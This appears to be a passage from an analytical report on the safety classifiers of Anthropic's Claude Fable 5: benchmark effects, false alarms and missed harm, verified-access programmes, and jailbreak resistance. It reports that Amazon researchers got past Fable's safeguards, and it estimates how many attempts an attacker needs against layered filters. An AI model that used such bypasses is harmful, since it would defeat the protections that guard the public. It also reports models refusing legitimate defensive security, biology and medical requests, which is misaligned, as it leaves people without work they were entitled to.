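| Let Opus answer the stopped tasks | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb* |
| Leave the stopped tasks out | *a* |

The first rule measures what a customer gets without fallback, and the second measures what they get with it. The third comes closest to measuring Fable itself, but the classifiers have removed much of the biology and cybersecurity from the tasks it covers.

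Three evaluators published results that show how much the choice matters:

| Test | With Opus as fallback | Stops counted as failures | Tasks that Fable did alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9 | Not given | Not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, run by Artificial Analysis | 53% | Not given | Not given |
| Vals Index | 75.15% | 74.92% | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56% | Not given |
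| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | Not given | 22.8% |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable before the launch with fallback to Opus on. Fable scored 64.9 on the company's index of ten tests, the highest score. Opus took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because hard science questions are less common in ordinary use than in these tests. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, Opus took over in 2% of tasks.

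On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable's blended score was more than 7 points above Opus's. Opus had answered 9% of the questions under Fable's name, and the published score doesn't show how many of those it got right. If it got about 46% of them right, roughly its score on the whole test, it contributed 4 of Fable's 53 points, and Fable would have scored about 49% with stops counted as failures, still ahead of Opus. But if Opus got all of the flagged questions right, Fable's own answers earned only 44 points, which would put it behind.

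Vals AI, another testing company, also switched fallback on because it met so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says this mainly affected four tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index barely changed, but Fable fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

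The gap between the two GPQA scores is *rb*, or 37.6 percentage points. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions, even if Opus answered all of those correctly. If both models were equally accurate on the questions they answered, the classifiers stopped about 40%, and Fable got 93% of the rest right. The score of 55.56% is therefore a poor measure of Fable's knowledge of science, though it fairly reflects what a customer without fallback would have received.

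The results in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) were the hardest to interpret because both models could work on the same task. The test is built from real projects by professionals in fields such as finance, engineering and medicine, and an agent passes a task only if its work gets full marks. The main results list pass rates of 22.0% under Fable's name and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, and 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex.

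Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did the work. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's unaided work.

The lower rate after a switch has several possible explanations. Opus is the weaker model, it may have lacked Fable's plan, and the flagged tasks may have been harder. Running Opus from the start on the same tasks would help separate these effects.

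The article's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% would then average 21.0%, not 22.0%. An average of 22.0% requires switches in only about 15% of tasks. Perhaps the 35% includes refusals that didn't lead to a switch, or comes from a different set of runs. Either way, the ranking against GPT-5.5 is uncertain, because the public test had 152 tasks and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

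A fourth evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, published no verified result at launch. It tests abstract reasoning and keeps some of its questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, and the foundation declined to submit its private questions on those terms.

In Vals AI's tests, the classifiers stopped nearly every question in biology and cybersecurity, so Fable's capabilities in those subjects could not be measured directly. DeepLearning.AI's article draws the same conclusion about Fable's capabilities in general, which is too strong. In subjects such as law, the classifiers rarely intervened and Fable wrote nearly all the answers itself.

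Scores could also change while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. The score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%, and nearly all of the loss came from tasks on diagnosing faults from a running system's records. On a separate test of professional work, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. A published result for "Fable 5" therefore needs to state the test date as well as the fallback setting.

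By September, Vals AI was publishing both kinds of score for the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback and 79.03% when every fallback counts as a failure. Of the 267 tasks, 23 involved a fallback. The scores differ by 16 tasks, so 16 of those 23 (70%) succeeded, compared with 86% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 attempted without a fallback.

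Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. The 8% it found in June was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show whether stops had become rarer. A fallback model that writes short answers could take over in many tasks and still produce few of the tokens.

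## False alarms and missed harm in deployed systems

Lowering a classifier's threshold trades missed harm for false alarms, and each extra catch usually costs more than the one before. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 requests about computer security, 100 of them harmful. These invented figures show what three thresholds might do:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
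|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1,120 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches eight more harmful requests and blocks 200 more harmless ones, or 25 per catch. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches the last two harmful requests and blocks another 900 harmless ones, or 450 per catch. A developer might accept that if the two requests could lead to an attack on a power grid, but probably not if they could lead to a defaced website. Anthropic faced this choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it revised its decision several times before the end of the year.

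### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Ambiguous requests clearly concern security and could help a defender or an attacker. At launch, the classifiers were meant to block ambiguous and harmful requests. They also blocked some requests that were probably benign, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin.

Four invented requests about a login page show where the lines fell:

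| Request | Class | Result at launch |
|---|---|---|
| "Why does this page crash when the password is blank?" | Benign | Fable answers |
| "Why is this old password code unsafe?" | Probably benign, inside the margin | Blocked |
| "Look for security holes in this page." | Ambiguous | Blocked |
| "Turn these three holes into a program that takes over the server." | Harmful | Blocked |

The page's owner would consider a block on any of the first three requests a false alarm, but each would need a different fix. Only the first block would be a plain error, which a more accurate classifier could prevent. The second request falls on the wrong side of a boundary that Anthropic could move. The classifier would be applying its rules correctly if it blocked the third, so Anthropic would have to change the rules.

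The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers first reaches the probably benign requests and gains little from them, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users.

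### Rates per session, per request and per topic

Anthropic reported at launch on 9 June that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including justified ones. The share of sessions with a false alarm must therefore have been below 5%.

That limit applies only to the average. Most biology and chemistry requests still went to Opus 4.8, which is possible if few people ask about those subjects. In this invented example, a fallback occurs in 4.5% of all sessions:

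| Subject | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Cybersecurity | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 65 | 0.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 450 | 4.5% |

A lawyer using this system would hardly notice the classifiers, but they would keep Fable from answering nearly all of a biologist's questions. Reports from the first week fit this pattern. According to Silicon Canals, the biology classifiers sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to the weaker model. Vals AI's results, described earlier, imply that the classifiers stopped at least 37.6% of its graduate-level science questions.

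A classifier's interruption rate is higher per session than per request, because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic's January 2026 system refused 0.05% of real exchanges, or one in 2,000. At that rate, a programming agent that makes 100 requests in a session has a 4.9% chance of at least one interruption, if the interruptions are independent. Fable's per-session figure of under 5% therefore doesn't show that its classifiers interrupted people a hundred times as often as the January system. Some increase is likely, though, because Fable's classifiers covered more subjects, and much more broadly.

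### The June suspension and the new classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier.

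Anthropic said that very little harm had been missed. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check it.

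Counting missed requests is therefore a poor measure of missed harm. Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score near zero on the first criterion. The scheme was still a draft in June, and it requires agreement on which other tools count as widely available.

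The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmless requests are flagged to close a gap the company considered minor. Mercor's comparison of the two releases, described earlier, offers a clue, since nearly all of Fable's lost points came from tasks on diagnosing software faults. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and a different wording might get past the classifier more often.

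### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the blocking of harmless questions became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

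A precise boundary is hard to draw in biology because good and bad projects can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can describe dangerous work as vaccine or drug research.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic released the new classifier in its own applications and on its developer platform on 6 August. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services got it later, so for a while the model's false alarm rate differed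 between products.

If the new classifier still stops everything it is supposed to stop, at least 85% of the launch version's biology fallbacks came from questions that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable to answer. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and gives no catch rate for either version.

The 85% reduction also doesn't benefit all users equally. In the invented example above, it would cut biology fallbacks from 285 sessions to about 43. If 40 of the 300 biology sessions came from professional researchers, all 40 could still fall back, and nearly all the improvement would go to patients and students. Anthropic intended roughly this outcome. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. Anthropic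 said in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Describing the same change, Anthropic's later announcement *Made with Fable 5.1* says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology fallbacks. Both percentages can be right only if nearly all the launch fallbacks were for elementary questions, or if the agreement is partly due to rounding.

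### Fable 5.1 and the later models

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says they produce 60% fewer false positives and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. The third request in the login example, which was ambiguous in June, is now acceptable. Allowing such requests reduces blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% came from greater accuracy.

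By late 2026, Anthropic's help pages described the following limits:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Helps with routine tasks, but users should expect high fallback rates | Answers everyday questions; a large fraction of dual-use ones fall back |
| Opus 5.5 | Scans source code for holes; attack tools, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs fall back | Answers everyday questions; dual-use ones fall back |
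| Opus 5 | As for Opus 5.5 | No fallback |

Anthropic says it gave Opus 5.5 stricter classifiers than Opus 5 because the newer model is more capable in biology. A newer model can therefore interrupt some users more often than an older one. A virologist who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would get a more capable model, but many of their questions would be sent back to Opus 5.

OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's release in September 2026, OpenAI said it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted and warned that the system might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI published no false alarm rate by subject, so Astra's safeguards can't be compared with Fable's.

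### Measurements on harmless scientific, medical and security questions

Researchers have measured false alarms on open guard models more directly than anyone outside the companies can measure Fable's. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four guards on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam.

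| Guard | Harmful questions caught | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 3 billion | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

(For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, the paper prints slightly higher catch rates that don't match its own counts. The percentages here follow the counts.)

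On 100,000 clinical questions like these, Llama Guard would block about 7,400 and OpenAI's service about 200. But OpenAI's service misses more than half of the harmful questions. Many of the harmful questions use the language of clinical practice or forensic medicine, which fits poorly into broad categories such as violence. Since the service returns scores, a hospital could catch more of them by setting a lower threshold. The choice of guard also matters, since Granite Guardian has fewer false alarms than ShieldGemma and misses fewer harmful questions.

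Llama Guard blocked some harmless questions, including one about which drugs relieve breathing difficulties in dying patients. A hospice nurse needs the answer, but the words "drug combinations" and "terminal" also appear in requests from people who want to kill someone.

A guard can also block useful answers to harmful questions. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the harmful questions. It handled most of the others well, for instance by declining and directing the user to medical help, which someone asking about an overdose may need urgently. It scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. With Llama Guard in front of it, the model gave about 17 fewer unsafe replies, a rate of 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3 because the guard replaced nearly all the useful replies with a bare block.

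*Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guards against the policies of particular organisations. On examples based on California State University's policies, the open tool LLM Guard flagged 6.7% of harmless texts and caught 77.5% of harmful ones, while Amazon's Bedrock guardrail flagged 4.6% and caught 59.5%. These figures are averages, and LLM Guard's results varied widely by category. In one category, it raised no false alarms but caught only 32% of harmful texts.

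A very low false alarm rate is hard to demonstrate. *BioFirewall*, a system that screens AI agents' plans for writing genomes, refused none of 288 legitimate research plans in its developers' own test. If *n* independent harmless cases produce no false alarms, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 288 plans this comes to about 1.03%, so *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges that the result doesn't establish a rate below 1%. Establishing a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 plans without an error. The developers also built the plans from fixed templates, which don't test unusual wording. They found and corrected false refusals caused by two wordings outside the test set.

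In security and biology, most published tests measure refusals by whole systems and don't isolate the guard. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) tested leading models on legitimate defensive tasks worded like attacks. The models refused 43.8% of requests to help harden systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They were more likely to refuse when told that the user had authority to do the work. Attackers often make the same claim, so models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign.

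*RefusalBench* ran 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design requests. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the target, which was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates on the same requests ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To measure whether a model refused the right requests, the researchers used

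*J* = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every request, or none, gets a *J* of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus but was no better at detecting high-risk requests, which suggests it refused more harmless ones.

In a follow-up test, changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models moved by 27 to 87 points. Nearly all of the Anthropic refusals also had the same recorded reason. *RefusalBench* attributes this pattern, which a separate classifier would produce, to Anthropic's surrounding system and not to the models' own judgement. But a high *J* isn't entirely good, because many of the high-risk requests had a legitimate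 purpose, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and a model that refuses them may be obstructing work on an antidote.

### Access for people who prove who they are

A classifier's only input is text, and an honest request can be worded identically to a dishonest one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or an intruder. If saying "I'm authorised" makes refusal more likely, as Borges and colleagues found, honest users need a way to establish their purpose outside the conversation.

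OpenAI's programme, which began in February 2026, relaxes restrictions on potentially high-risk security work for people who verify their identity. A further, invitation-only tier offers more permissive models. Members still may not steal data, spread malware or test systems without permission.

Anthropic has two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. They grew out of Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that early access gave these organisations time to repair vulnerabilities before attackers obtained similar models. Programme members can use a Mythos model, which is the corresponding Fable model with some safeguards relaxed. The other safeguards stay in place, so a verified biologist doesn't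 also get help with cyberattacks.

The case for these programmes can be put in numbers. Let *π* be the share of the public's requests in some field that are harmful and *m* the share of those that the classifier misses. If *π<sub>v</sub>* is the harmful share among verified users, then switching the classifier off for them lets through no more harm per request than the public already gets past it, provided that

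*π<sub>v</sub>* ≤ *mπ*

If a company switches off a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests for verified users, verification has to make harmful requests at least 20 times rarer to provide the same protection. If the classifier misses only 1%, verification has to make them at least 100 times rarer. This calculation makes verification look safer than it is because it treats all harmful requests as equally bad. Verified users may include trained biologists with laboratories, who can do far more with a dangerous answer than most people can.

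Events in September are relevant to that objection. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, there were five such cases, all involving scientists. Checking credentials alone would not have kept these people out. A programme that also reviews the research project and monitors how members use the model has a better chance. Five cases selected by a company's investigators can't show how common such misuse is among scientists, and research that could support a weapon isn't necessarily meant for one.

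Another objection is that verification reaches people slowly. At Fable's launch in June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. In August it announced the first participants, while other biology and chemistry researchers still had to use Opus models. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards, was available only to US organisations, so a laboratory in Kenya with an equally good reason for its work had to wait.

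Programmes can also lag behind new models. An Anthropic help page stated that Opus 5.5 wasn't available in the cybersecurity programme, so a verified team had to choose between the newer model and the looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists Opus 5.5 among the models security teams can apply for.

Verification is most useful to people who work in a restricted field every day. A student with one question about toxins won't apply to a programme to ask it, and most of the biology false alarms at Fable's launch probably came from people like that. The August rewrite helped them instead. Verified access seems the better remedy for professionals whose requests will always look dangerous, as long as the company doesn't treat membership as proof of good intentions.

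Companies can also use identity to tighten the limits. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, and Anthropic uses "account trust signals" on its Opus models. This lets a company restrict suspicious users without adding false alarms for everyone else. It disadvantages honest specialists, who trigger more flags than other people and may not know that their account is trusted less.

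### How much harm gets through

Missed harm is harder to measure than false alarms because attackers who succeed have every reason to keep quiet, while users whose harmless questions are blocked can complain. Most of the evidence comes from people the companies invited to attack their systems, reported bypasses and later investigations. The five scientists' cases are known from later investigations. The scientists had already used Claude for their research, so the checks at the time seem to have let at least some of it through.

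Fable 5 mostly withstood the attacks that testers were invited to make. Before the launch, participants in a bug-bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours on its cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner found that Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, according to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. That experts got partway so quickly is a reason to doubt that a well-funded group would fail given months.

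*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much weaker than the model it guards can't reliably catch every harmful output.

Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. It combines the model's training, classifiers, and later analysis of patterns of misuse. Storing prompts and replies for 30 days helps it find attacks spread over many requests, though it has exempted some business customers from this storage since September.

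OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker facing only the model's refusals would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed. Suppose a classifier is added that misses 5% of the remaining 8.5%, and that its errors are independent of the model's. Then about 0.4% of attempts succeed, and the attacker needs around 235 on average. If the company closes an account after 20 flagged attempts, the attacker uses up about 12 accounts.

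Karne's tests of text guards showed that the errors of different layers aren't independent, so the true number of attempts would probably be lower. An attacker also has to make these attempts only once to find a jailbreak that works on many requests, and can then use or share it until the company blocks it. Both companies have therefore set up teams that respond to reported jailbreaks around the clock.
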